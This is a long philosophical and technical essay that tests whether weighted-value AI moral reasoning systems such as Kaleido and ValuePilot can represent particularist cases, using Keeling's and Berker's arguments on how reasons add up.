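| Saturday's lie | Honesty | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Saturday's lie | Loyalty | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Saturday's lie | Free time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Sunday's bluff | Honesty | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
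| Sunday's bluff | Enjoyment | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sunday's bluff | Playing as agreed | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For the lie, "opposes" totals 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, "supports" totals 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and "either" totals 0.25, so the verdict is against Ruth.

For the bluff, "supports" comes to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.51, "opposes" to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, and "either" to 0.51, so the verdict is in her favour. If the game is dull and enjoyment is no longer on the list, "supports" falls to 0.61 but is still the largest of the three, so the verdict correctly stays the same.

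Suppose the classifiers don't adjust for the game and score honesty exactly as they did on Saturday. The bluff still passes in an enjoyable game, by 1.46 to 1.08, but fails in a dull one, by 0.56 to 1.08. A fixed penalty for dishonesty produced the same mistake in the first section, and the formula hasn't prevented it. Whether Kaleido judges the dull game correctly depends entirely on how it scores honesty before adding up the scores.

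Honesty can add little to the sum either because the classifier rates it as barely relevant or because it rates it as relevant but not opposed to the act. In the table, honesty adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the case against bluffing. A relevance of 0.1 with an "opposes" probability of 1 would also add 0.10, but it would mean that honesty is probably irrelevant to the game and would count against the bluff if it were relevant. A tester should therefore record relevance and valence separately, not just their product.

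The developers point out that users can give a weight of zero to any value they want to ignore. With honesty at zero, the bluff passes in every version of the game. But the same setting would apply to the lie on Saturday, which would still fail, by 0.64 to 0.81, but only because Ruth was disloyal. The user would have corrected the explanation for the bluff but made the explanation for the lie wrong, because it would no longer count Ruth's dishonesty.

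### What the accuracy figures measure

Kaleido's developers checked most of these parts against human judgment. They had three crowdworkers assess every entry for a tenth of the situations in ValuePrism. All three approved 91% of the entries and 87% of the valence labels.

However, the standard was lenient. Crowdworkers had to pass an explanation they disagreed with if someone else could find it reasonable. They also had to judge each valence label "based on the provided explanation", so a label that followed from a poor explanation could count as correct. In a separate survey, more than 600 people in the United States said whether they themselves agreed with the entries. They agreed with 81% on average, and 30% of the time they said a perspective was missing, although many didn't say which.

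On 700 entries that Kaleido had not trained on, crowdworkers accepted 92.0% of its valence labels and 93.1% of GPT-4's. But across all the test data, Kaleido chose the same label as GPT-4 only 80.8% of the time. If that rate held for the 700 entries, the two models disagreed on about 19% of them. Since the crowdworkers rejected only 8% of Kaleido's labels and 7% of GPT-4's, they would then have accepted two different labels for at least 4% of the entries. In many of these cases, one of the labels was probably "either", which is hard to call wrong.

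The 92% figure is also weak evidence that Kaleido responds to context. A value like honesty counts the same way in most everyday situations, so a lookup table that gave each value its most common label might also score well. A tester should run such a table as a baseline, because only Kaleido's margin above it would show that the model was responding to the case.

Kaleido's relevance scores look weaker. The developers collected 18 judgments on each of the 700 entries and compared the model's score with the share of people who found the entry relevant. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on model size. The main version's correlation was 0.30, which means its score accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's answers. The same model was right 88.4% of the time on its own test data, which included the borrowed negatives. One would expect a gap like this from a classifier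 that had learned topical fit, and the developers acknowledge that the training comes closer to predicting what GPT-4 would list than what people find relevant.

GPT-4 had written all 700 entries for the situations in question, so most were probably relevant, which left Kaleido little variation to predict. A fairer test would also include values that suit the topic but don't bear on the case.

To test the verdicts, the developers compared Kaleido with Delphi on Commonsense Norm Bank, a large collection of human moral judgments. Only Delphi had been trained on these judgments. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on four parts of the collection. "Adjusted" figures include a simple statistical correction that fits Kaleido's scores to the answers in each part.

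| Part | Most common answer | Kaleido | Kaleido, adjusted | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 63.1 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 51.6 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 50.0 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry | 46.7 | 48.2 | 63.0 | 78.0 |

On ETHICS and Moral Stories, Kaleido beats always guessing the most common answer by at least 25 points, so its list of values clearly carries information about right and wrong. Even after adjustment, it trails Delphi by 8 to 15 points. Delphi's training on the same kind of judgments could explain some or all of this gap, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by going through values. Measuring that loss would require training two models of the same size on the same verdicts and allowing one of them to use only the list.

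The list may be more useful for showing how contested an act is. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Kaleido's lead developer, Sorensen (2025), used how evenly Kaleido's scores were spread to tell ambiguous moral scenarios from clear ones, which worked 81% of the time with the best cut-off. Sorensen also lists as limitations that ValuePrism's values are mostly descriptions of a few words and that many of its situations centre on moral dilemmas. An entry that reads "honesty" leaves out the fuller reason that some generalists would give, such as that the act deceives someone who hasn't agreed to it.

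### When the label and the explanation disagree

The developers printed Kaleido's output for ten randomly chosen situations. For "Gambling with my boss", the explanation for loyalty is that gambling "may show loyalty if it is an occasional or harmless event", but the label is "opposes". For a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut in, the explanation for respect is that honking may show respect by expressing concern for other people's well-being, but the label is again "opposes".

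Taken literally, both are evaluative flips, which Dancy would allow and many generalists would treat as mistakes.

The honking case is almost certainly an error in the explanation. The label is right because honking ten times is disrespectful, and it is hard to think of a case in which honking shows respect and is worse for that reason. The same output contains another mistake. Safety supports the honking when listed as a value and opposes it when listed as a right, but the explanation for the right describes the danger of cutting someone off, which is what the other driver did.

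Loyalty is less clear. Kaleido's label may be about loyalty to the company, which gambling with the boss could betray. The label would then be an ordinary judgment that the act fails to serve the value. If an employee gambles to please the boss, loyalty could instead make the gambling more servile and therefore worse, but the output includes no such explanation.

The explanation can't settle the question, because Kaleido produces it separately from the label. It is a plausible sentence about loyalty and gambling, not a record of how Kaleido chose the label. The printed label also doesn't show how close the decision was, because it is only the most probable of the three. Kaleido would print "opposes" at 40% if the other two had 30% each.

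A single label also can't separate factual flips from evaluative ones. Let *s* be +1 if the act serves the value and −1 if it sets the value back. Let *d* be +1 if serving the value counts in favour of the act and −1 if it counts against. The value's contribution then has the sign of s × d. Gambling that betrays loyalty has s = −1 and d = +1. Gambling that shows a loyalty nobody should admire has s = +1 and d = −1. Both products are −1, and Kaleido's label records only the product. To tell the two cases apart, the tester would have to write the missing fact into the situation, for example "Gambling with my boss, which shows my loyalty", and see whether Kaleido still labels loyalty as opposing the act.

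Even a label that held up to this might reflect general disapproval of the act. For "Stealing candy from a baby", all seven entries, including happiness, oppose the theft. This resembles Dancy's example of Little Joe and the worms. But according to the explanation, the thief may enjoy the candy while the baby is unhappy, so happiness may oppose the theft simply because the theft causes more misery than joy.

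The developers also wrote descriptions of ten plainly bad acts, including breaking a promise without a good reason and buying food just to let it go to waste, and Kaleido generated nothing in support of any of them. They took this as limited evidence that Kaleido doesn't invent arguments for indefensible acts. The result would be the same if the model judged each act as a whole and labelled every value to match.

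### Models with fixed weights

Kaleido computes both relevance and valence for each act. In other systems, how well an act serves each value depends on the situation, but the importance of each value is fixed.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, learn such a system from people's choices between pairs of options. Their method estimates how well each option serves each value, which it assumes a whole society agrees on, and then sorts people into groups with different priorities. A group's score for an option *e* is

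A(e) = w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + wₘAₘ(e)

where A₁(e) is how well the option serves the first value and w₁ is the weight that the group gives to that value. The weights are positive and add up to 1. They differ between groups but stay the same from one option to the next.

Because every weight is positive, serving a value better can never lower an option's score. In the notation above, *d* is always +1. The model can produce factual flips, since A₁(e) changes with the option, but it can't produce an evaluative flip, whatever data it learns from. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the model on choices between train routes, where this limit probably does no harm because a cheaper ticket seldom counts against a journey. The model could accommodate Ruth's bluff only if the bluff were scored as neutral on honesty.

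The system in Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ValuePilot*, looks more flexible. A neural network reads a household scenario together with a possible action and scores the action from −1 to +1 on six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. The user rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. For each value the system then computes

r = 0.3m + 0.7ρ

where ρ is the action's score on the value, and *m* measures how closely the strength of that score, ignoring its sign, matches the importance that the user gave to the value. After multiplying *r* by a factor that depends on the scenario, the system compares the actions in pairs and ranks them.

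An earlier version of the work, also called *ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025), describes preferences as influencing decisions in "nonlinear and context-dependent ways". The formula is nonlinear, but each value always counts in the same direction. If ρ rises by 0.1, the second term adds 0.07, while *m* can fall by at most 0.1, which subtracts at most 0.03. The net rise is therefore at least 0.04, and the later steps preserve it. As a result, an action never ranks lower because it serves fairness better. The model could not represent Sandis's man with the scarf, whose even-handedness seems to make his conduct worse.

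The scenario factor is equally limited. Its formula outputs numbers between about 0.50 and 0.73, so it can strengthen or weaken a value's contribution, like an intensifier or attenuator, but it can't remove the contribution as a disabler would. A disabler could still take effect earlier, if the scenario led the network to score the action near zero.

The system still predicted ordinary choices. In a study with 40 people and 11 household scenarios, Luo and colleagues found that its rankings matched people's own more closely than the rankings from GPT-5 and other language models of the time did. Household decisions may rarely require a value to count for an option in one case and against it in another. But the system's six values don't include honesty, so it could not represent what was wrong with Ruth's lie.

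Fixed weights can also describe a decision-maker. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, presented 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 physicians. (They call their instrument VALUEPRISM, but it is unrelated to Kaleido's dataset.) Each dilemma offers two recommendations. For each of four values (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice), a tag records whether a recommendation promotes the value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). An involuntary psychiatric hold, for example, promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. The researchers fitted one weight per value to each decision-maker's choices in all 50 cases.

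This separates two questions that Kaleido's label merges. The tags record whether an act serves a value, and the weights measure how much that counts. But with only one weight per value across all cases, a physician who cares a great deal about autonomy at the end of life and hardly at all during an epidemic would appear to care about it moderately.

When eight other physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed on 59% of the tags. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician tagged a value as neutral and the other didn't, so they seldom split between "supports" and "opposes". If trained people find it harder to judge whether a value bears on a case than which side it favors, Kaleido's weak relevance scores are less surprising. A test limited to "supports" and "opposes" would also miss most disagreements.

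### Newer designs

Systems from the past year vary these parts in ways that matter for particularism. *VISPA* (2026) describes a method that helps a language model answer from several moral perspectives. It measures relevance with a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. It then keeps a set number of the highest-scoring values and writes a perspective from each, without adding anything up. This selection worked better than choosing values at random. But the list is equally long for every input, so honesty might stay on it for Ruth's bluff merely because no better candidate was available, whereas Kaleido's threshold could in principle remove it.

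The labelling prompt in *BayesBench* (2026) takes the opposite approach to valence. The stories come from people who want to know whether they were in the wrong, and the prompt asks how each piece of information would affect a judge who heard nothing else. The overall story must not influence the label. This guards against labels that merely repeat the verdict, the problem that Kaleido's candy example raised.

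The drawback is that the prompt builds atomism into the data by having each fact labeled alone. "She told her friend something false" would count against Ruth in both of her stories. "They had agreed to play a bluffing game" would presumably be neutral, since a judge who heard only that couldn't tell who was in the wrong. The agreement matters because it changes how the false statement counts, and separate labels don't capture that effect.

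*Morality is Contextual* (2025) attaches its weights to the circumstances. Its system groups scenarios into moral contexts learned from human judgments, and gives each contextual feature a weight for how strongly it pulls a scenario towards a given context. The system reached 82% accuracy, compared with 54% and 46% for two standard statistical methods. A particularist should find this description more informative than a list of values, because a user could look up whether an agreement to play moves a false statement into a different context. The system is still the kind McKeever and Ridge had in mind, in which a finite rule determines how reasons vary with context.

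*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) concerns the last step, in which the model combines its values. It examined how ten leading language models judged people described by two acts. Adding up the scores for the single acts explained 73% of the variation in these judgments, but the study found that the models were not simply adding.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, object that adding up values settles every conflict automatically. Their proposed model of a person's moral priorities keeps each priority separate, so it can distinguish two kinds of indecision. Someone who has to choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers feels strong reasons on both sides, while someone who has to choose between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag feels none on either. If a model outputs only the difference between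 support and opposition, both cases come out as zero. Kaleido's three sums would distinguish them if the tester recorded the totals before converting them to percentages, because 3 against 3 indicates a dilemma and 0.1 against 0.1 indicates indifference.

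## Working out what a weighted list of values can represent

Before writing any test cases, a tester can work out which patterns of verdict a model's formula allows. Training cannot make the model produce a pattern that its formula rules out. A formula with fixed weights allows too few patterns to fit some moral cases. If the scores depend on context, the formula can fit so many patterns that matching the right verdicts proves little about it.

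### The additive model

On the additive model, the verdict depends only on the sum of separately weighted reasons. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives a precise version. A situation consists of factors, each of which either obtains or doesn't. The number xᵢ is 1 if factor *i* obtains and −1 if it doesn't. Its weight, wᵢ, stays the same in every situation. If the weight is positive, the factor's presence counts for the act and its absence counts equally against it. If the weight is negative, the reverse holds. The total is

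S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Under a strict threshold, one ought to act if and only if S is greater than 0. Under a weak threshold, one also ought to act when S equals 0. The choice matters only when the reasons balance exactly.

Suppose you are deciding whether to see the dentist. Having a toothache has a made-up weight of 3, and having to pay has a weight of −1. You add a factor's weight if it is present and subtract it if it is absent, and you ought to go if the total is positive. With a toothache, the total is 3 + 1 = 4 if the visit is free and 3 − 1 = 2 if you have to pay. Without a toothache, the totals are −2 and −4, so you ought to go if and only if your tooth hurts.

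Changing x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the total by 2w₁, whatever the other factors are. In this example, a toothache adds 6 whether or not the dentist charges. A factor therefore can't count in favour of one act, against another, and not at all for a third, so the formula is atomistic. This independence also lets philosophers learn about a factor by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. Shelly Kagan has criticised this method's additive assumption.

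### Exactly one of two

Keeling imagines a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth. It has one switch in London and one in Chicago, and it explodes if and only if one switch is up and the other is down. Both are up now. Two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to get past guards and flip a different switch at midnight. We ought to panic if exactly one gets through, but if both do, both switches will be down and the bomb won't explode.

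Let x₁ be 1 if the London villain gets through, and x₂ be 1 if the Chicago villain does. With a weak threshold, the weights would have to meet four conditions:

- Both get through, so we ought not to panic: w₁ + w₂ < 0
- Only the London villain does, so we ought to: w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0
- Only the Chicago villain does, so we ought to: −w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0
- Neither does, so we ought not to: −w₁ − w₂ < 0

Adding the top and bottom lines gives 0 < 0, which is impossible, so no such weights exist. A strict threshold doesn't help, because the two middle lines would then add up to 0 > 0. Adding a constant *b* to every total doesn't help either, because the top and bottom lines would then require 2*b* to be negative, while the middle lines would require it to be at least 0.

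On a graph, the four situations are the corners of a square. An additive formula divides the square with a straight line and gives one verdict on each side. The two corners at which we ought to panic are diagonally opposite, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. Researchers in machine learning have known about this limit since at least Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969). There are 16 ways to assign verdicts to the four combinations of two yes-or-no factors, and a sum with a freely chosen threshold can produce all of them except this one and its opposite. With four factors, it can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible patterns, although most of the missing ones would make no moral sense.

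The opposite pattern, in which one ought to act when both factors are present or neither is, comes up in an example of John Horty's. He is considering an afternoon run. Heat is a reason not to run, and so is rain, but the two together might be a weaker reason than either alone because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* presents the case in this form. In Keeling's stricter version, one ought to run if and only if it is both hot and raining or neither hot nor raining.

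Horty's milder version leads to the same pattern if the reason to run has the right strength. Suppose that reason is worth 2, heat or rain alone counts 3 against running, and heat and rain together count only 1 against it. The totals are 2 on a cool dry day, −1 on a hot dry day, −1 on a cool wet day and 1 on a hot wet day. If heat and rain added up, the total for the hot wet day would be 2 − 3 − 3 = −4.

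An evaluative flip can have this shape too. An aunt does well to check that she is spending the same on each of her nephews, but a similar check spoils a man's gift to his oldest friend. Let x₁ be 1 if the giver checks and 0 if not, and let x₂ be 1 if the present is for a nephew and 0 if it is for the friend. If the aunt ought to check and the man ought not to, the giver acts well when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or both 0. No fixed weights can produce those verdicts. If the flip were too weak to change a verdict, fixed weights might get every verdict right, but they would still get the contribution of checking wrong for either the aunt or the man.

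### Whether these are the real reasons

Defenders of the additive model reply that such cases misdescribe the reasons. The reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a particular villain got past the guards. Alternatively, a villain's success may be a reason, but a derivative one, which counts only because of some more basic reason. If only basic reasons have to add up, the bomb case is not a counterexample. Likewise, the basic reason against the run may be how miserable it would be, with heat and rain mattering only because they affect that.

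According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, everyone now rejects the claim that reasons always add up. The claim fails for derivative reasons and for reasons that overlap. The fact that shooting Vic would cause pain is a reason not to shoot, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding them would count some of the pain twice. Kaleido made this mistake when it counted the environment three times in its verdict on cycling to work. The philosopher Chris Tucker defends the narrower principle that basic reasons that don't overlap add up as long as enablers, intensifiers and the like stay fixed. This principle is compatible with holism because it doesn't cover cases where those factors change.

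Nair tests the reply about derivative reasons on a case of belief. John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely found together, and you wonder whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Learning that John is coming makes this more likely, and so does learning that Bill is coming, but learning that both are coming rules it out. The example shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's moral intuitions. Here too, one can say that the reasons are derivative, since John's coming is primarily a reason to believe that he will come without Bill.

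But the reply fails to cover some cases that adding is supposed to explain. In another of Nair's examples, you must pay a $25 toll to cross a bridge to reach a film and a restaurant. Suppose the film is worth $20 to you and the restaurant $15. Neither alone would justify the toll, but together they do, since they are worth $35. Yet the film is a basic reason only to watch the film, and the restaurant is a basic reason only to eat there. No single act has both as basic reasons, so a rule that adds only basic reasons for the same act doesn't apply to crossing the bridge. Adding the derivative reasons to cross doesn't work either, because if the film and the dinner are at the same time, the two together give no stronger reason to cross than one of them does.

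Fixed weights suit a list of values better than a list of facts about weather and tolls. Keeling reports that Roger Crisp takes honesty and justice to be ultimate reasons, so someone who agrees with Crisp could hold that a model's values add up even though heat and rain don't. The model must then turn facts into values before adding them, and that step has to handle any pattern like the bomb's. The cases of the aunt and the man with the scarf remain a problem, because fairness is already on the list of values. To keep the fixed weights, a defender would have to deny that fairness can count for an act in one case and against an act in another.

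### Both needed, or either enough

Keeling thinks these replies successfully defend the additive model against the bomb and run examples, but offers a dilemma meant to be harder to escape. In a conjunctive case, one ought to act if and only if two factors are both present, while in a disjunctive case, one ought to act if and only if at least one of them is. Both patterns are common, and neither involves reasons that interfere with each other.

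Keeling gives two moral examples. In the first, a witness has to affirm or deny having seen the defendant plotting against the state. Affirming it would be honest if the witness saw this, and just if the state is legitimate. The witness ought to affirm it only if doing so would be both honest and just. In the second, you promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people if you could afford to, and you now pass someone in need. Your promise is enough reason to give, and so is the kindness of giving.

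If both factors have a weight of 1, the totals are the same in the two examples:

| Situation | Total | Strict threshold | Weak threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors obtain | 2 | Act | Act |
| Only one obtains | 0 | Don't act | Act |
| Neither obtains | −2 | Don't act | Don't act |

The strict threshold gives the right verdicts for the witness and the wrong ones for the promise, and the weak threshold does the opposite. Changing the weights doesn't help. For a disjunctive case with a strict threshold, w₁ − w₂ and −w₁ + w₂ would both have to be positive, but they add up to 0. For a conjunctive case with a weak threshold, both would have to be negative, which is impossible for the same reason.

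A defender could again say that the reasons are not basic. Keeling admits that nobody can rule this out without an agreed list of basic reasons, but argues that denying either pattern would create a problem. If there were no disjunctive cases, something would have to prevent two sufficient reasons from occurring together. Presumably one reason would disable the other, so they would not be independent. If there were no conjunctive cases, there would be little point in adding reasons up, since one could just check whether any single reason was sufficient.

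One could instead use a strict threshold in some cases and a weak one in others, but something has to determine which applies. Whether the case is conjunctive or disjunctive can't determine this, because that depends on the verdicts. A ranking of the factors can't either, because the same factors can require different thresholds. Keeling imagines one witness who must say whether Defendants 1 and 2 both entered a bank, and another who must say whether at least one of them did. The first statement requires the witness to have seen both people, and the second requires only one. Honesty and justice can also follow either pattern. An examiner tells a student that the office has swapped her mark with that of her friend, who is in tears over the low one. Telling the friend would be both honest and just, and either would be reason enough. Leaving the choice to judgment doesn't help either. If the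 judgment follows a principle, the principle could replace it, and otherwise the verdict is arbitrary.

Adding a constant to every total can produce either pattern, but no single constant produces both. With weights of 1, a constant of −1 makes both factors necessary, and a constant of +1 makes either sufficient. Keeling also objects that nothing in our experience of deliberating corresponds to such a constant. The toll in the bridge example seems to correspond to one, since it is a standing reason that makes both the film and the restaurant necessary. Keeling can accept this, because the dilemma applies only to cases where the background reasons balance.

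Imprecise weights don't remove the dilemma, because one still has to choose a rule for acting on them. Suppose each weight is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and only one factor obtains. The total could be anywhere from 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Either factor is enough if one ought to act when some way of making the weights precise gives a positive total, but both are needed if every way must give one. Coding an absent factor as 0 instead of −1 allows disjunctive cases under a strict threshold but leaves no way to represent conjunctive ones.

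The moral examples look less troublesome if a model can also mark a value as neutral, as Chandak and colleagues did when they used 1, −1 and 0 for their clinical dilemmas. With equal weights, an honest but unjust affirmation scores 1 − 1 = 0, so under a strict threshold the witness ought not to make it. Keeping a promise that isn't kind scores 1 + 0 = 1, so you ought to keep it. The same threshold now gives the right verdict in both cases. Injustice is a reason against testifying, but the mere absence of kindness is no reason to break a promise, and two-valued factors treat the two alike. Keeling's proof holds for two-valued factors, but a designer can avoid the dilemma in these examples by allowing a neutral mark.

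### What context-dependent scores can match

A neutral mark doesn't help with the aunt and the man with the scarf, because serving fairness still adds the same amount in both cases when the weights are fixed.

Kaleido's formula, which multiplies each value's relevance by its valence and adds up the results, has no such limit because both numbers can depend on the whole situation. A formula of this form can match any assignment of verdicts to situations. One value can have a relevance of 1 in every situation, with a valence of +1 where the verdict is favourable and −1 where it isn't, while every other value has a relevance of 0. The total then always agrees with the verdict. This doesn't show whether a real network would learn such scores.

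Here is one way to score the presents, with made-up numbers. Each cell adds the contribution of fairness to that of affection.

| Fairness changes sides | Present for a nephew | Present for an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Giver checks | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 |
| Giver doesn't check | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

These scores are what a particularist about values might expect. Checking serves fairness in both columns, but that counts against the act when the present is for a friend. Someone who follows Ross could keep the valence of fairness constant and say that checking on a friend's present is cold:

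| Fairness stays the same | Present for a nephew | Present for an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Giver checks | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Giver doesn't check | −0.5 + 0 = −0.5 | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 |

The totals are identical, so we can't tell from the verdicts which account the model fits. Replacing "fairness" with "punctuality" in the upper table would also leave every total unchanged. The model can match the four verdicts easily because it has eight numbers to adjust, one for each of the two values in each of the four situations, whereas with fixed weights it would have only two. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 situations, and each value could have a separate score in each of them.

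All of the moral reasoning therefore happens in the functions that produce the scores. The scores of 0.5 and −1 already reflect the judgments that the present is for a friend and that checking would be cold, and adding the scores explains neither judgment. The scores are informative only if a tester can check them separately from the verdict, for example by asking people whether fairness counts for or against the man's check, a point on which the two tables differ.

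### Scoring one value at a time

Kaleido scores each value without using the scores of the others, but each score can depend on every fact in the description. If the importance of honesty depends on whether the act is disloyal, Kaleido has to assess the disloyalty again when it scores honesty, and nothing ensures that this assessment agrees with its score for loyalty.

Some philosophical views would make this difficulty severe. John McDowell holds that the requirements of virtue can silence opposing reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, eating a third doughnut would be gluttonous, so for a virtuous person the pleasure of eating it is no reason to do so. On one reading, the reasons for refraining silence the pleasure once they are strong enough to require refraining. A model that scored pleasure separately would then have to reach a verdict before it could score pleasure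 at zero. The encyclopedia describes the view as odd, because a close contest between reasons would suddenly become one with no opposition. A designer who accepts the view anyway would need a model in which the scores can affect one another.

A zero can also mean several things. Honesty might contribute nothing in each of these cases:

| Case | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
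| Ruth bluffs in the card game | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth chooses a blue scarf instead of a green one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom makes a true but misleading remark | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the card game, a reason that normally applies is disabled. In the choice of scarf, there was never a reason at all, and in Tom's remark, two aspects of honesty balance each other. The notation in *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) has the same ambiguity, because a feature gets a zero both when the act lacks it and when the act has it but it gives no reason.

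Keeping support and opposition separate would distinguish Tom's remark from the bluff and the scarf, but would not distinguish those two from each other. In the model that Flanigan and Si propose, a priority that makes no difference to a choice, for whatever reason, adds nothing to either tally. One can still tell a disabled reason from an irrelevant one by changing the background. If Tom had never agreed to play, Ruth's false statement would count against her, but the colour of her scarf would still be irrelevant.

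### Whether particularists can still speak of reasons

Berker argues that many particularists hold two claims that together leave them without a clear notion of a reason. In the three-level picture of morality he describes, ordinary facts determine which reasons there are, with their valences (whether they count for or against an act) and weights, and these reasons determine whether the act is right or wrong. The first claim, holism, is that how the facts determine the reasons depends on context. The second is that no finite formula describes how the reasons determine whether the act is right or wrong.

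He compares this to physics. In Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two bodies depends only on their masses and the distance between them, and the total force on a body is the sum of the individual forces. If the force between two bodies could change or reverse whenever a third appeared, and no formula described how the forces combined, it would be hard to say what an individual force was. We could not use it to predict what a body would do under that force alone or how the total would change.

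Berker considers several possible meanings of "reason." A reason for an act might be a consideration that would settle the matter if no others were present. But then, if lying is wrong in isolation, there is a reason against lying in every case, which holism denies. A reason might instead be a consideration whose removal would make the act less right. Dancy rejects this because friendship may be a reason to do something for someone, even though doing it for someone who wasn't a friend would be better still.

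The remaining possibility is that a reason for an act contributes to its being right, or counts in its favour. Berker thinks this makes sense only if a reason for an act always strengthens the overall case for it and a reason against always weakens it. He calls a rule of combination with this property quasi-additive. Suppose a reason against an act has a weight of −3 and a reason for it has a weight of 2. Adding them gives −1. Cubing the first before adding gives −27 + 2 = −25, and this rule is still quasi-additive because the reason against the act weakens the case for it. Squaring the first instead gives 9 + 2 = 11, so the reason against the act strengthens the case for it. Berker asks how particularists know that the rule of combination isn't like this if they can't write it down.

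Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers that particularists may not need to know how reasons combine. Suppose we sometimes add reasons as they stand and sometimes double the reasons against before adding, and no finite rule tells us when to do which. A reason against an act would still always count against it. Berker had anticipated this kind of mix and replied that rules which each count reasons in the right direction can combine into one that doesn't. For example, if the total drops by 500 whenever a certain reason is worth exactly 10, that reason in effect contributes −490. Lechler points out that only some mixes have this flaw, and that particularists could also appeal to experience if reasons have counted in the expected direction in every case so far.

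A further difficulty is Dancy's claim that a second reason on the same side can make a case weaker. Lechler illustrates this with a choice between two bars, one with live music and one without. Suppose live music counts 3 for the first bar and the musicians' lack of skill counts 5 against it, for a total of −2. You then learn that they play folk music, which you don't much like, so that counts 1 against going. But bad playing bothers you less in folk music, so the lack of skill now counts only 2 against, and the total rises to 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. Learning of a reason not to go has made going more attractive. Lechler says that the folk music's direct contribution is still negative, and that the improvement comes from its separate role as an attenuator, which weakens another reason. On Dancy's picture, people revise the weights as each new fact comes in, rather than fixing all the reasons first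 and then combining them.

This shows that a person can accept both particularist claims and still use the word "reason" coherently. It explains less well why anyone should expect reasons to count in the right direction if no rule that can be stated makes them do so.

One can avoid the problem by accepting only holism and using a context-dependent sum. The scores can vary from case to case, but a finite formula combines them, and a contribution of 0.5 always raises the total by 0.5. Berker says that particularists could take this position, but he doubts that many would want to. They would have to discuss whether the right act must have the highest total or merely a high enough one, which is the sort of moral theory they distrust. Kaleido's designers faced a similar choice and let the largest of its three sums settle the verdict.

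Such a model also keeps part of the idea that one can find a reason by removing it and seeing what changes. Deleting honesty from the list changes the totals by exactly what honesty contributed, but deleting the false statement from the story may also change the score of every other value.

Berker suggests that particularists might do better to give up individual reasons and let the whole situation determine the verdict. Delphi, which lists no values, works roughly this way. Particularists who did this would lose their usual argument against principles, which starts from examples of a reason that favors an act in one case and counts against it in another.

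### Putting the context inside the reason

An atomist can accept all these verdicts and deny that any reason changed. On this view, the aunt's full reason to check is that she is dividing money among people with equal claims, and that would count in favour of checking in any situation. The man with the scarf was not dividing money among people with equal claims, so he did not have this reason.

In the formula, this means adding a factor that combines the others. Let x₃ = x₁x₂, which is 1 when both factors are present or both are absent, and −1 when only one is present. If x₃ has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0, the total gives the right verdict for the run in all four kinds of weather. Changing the weight of x₃ to −1 gives the right verdicts for the bomb. Fixed weights can therefore represent the patterns they missed before, as long as someone adds the right combination to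 the list.

*The Composition of Reasons* (2013) develops the idea that reasons can be parts of larger reasons. Suppose whisky would make you happy, while water is healthy and cheap. Happiness may outweigh health and cheapness separately, but not together. The paper proposes that health and cheapness form a larger reason, whose weight is their combined weight. Dancy objects that if this larger reason existed, one would have to weigh it along with the others, which would create a still larger reason, and so on without end. The paper replies that combining a reason with something it already contains gives the same reason. Larger reasons differ in this way from numerical scores, since adding a score to itself doubles it.

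Someone can accept larger reasons without being committed to atomism. The paper argues that the largest reasons, which include everything that bears on an option, are the fundamental ones. If so, heat and rain together could have a weight that nobody could calculate from their separate weights.

The number of combinations is also a problem for atomists. Seven factors have 127 combinations, counting each factor by itself, and 20 factors have more than a million. At the extreme, one could describe a situation completely and treat "telling a lie in exactly this situation" as a single feature. That feature would never change its valence, because it could never occur in a different context. Berker calls such counterexamples to holism cheap and suggests that holists could exclude them by limiting their claim to features that can be stated in a finite or helpful way. Keeling requires the factors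 to be logically independent for a similar reason. Once x₁ and x₂ are fixed, so is x₃, and a sum that relies on such combinations may be additive only in a trivial sense.

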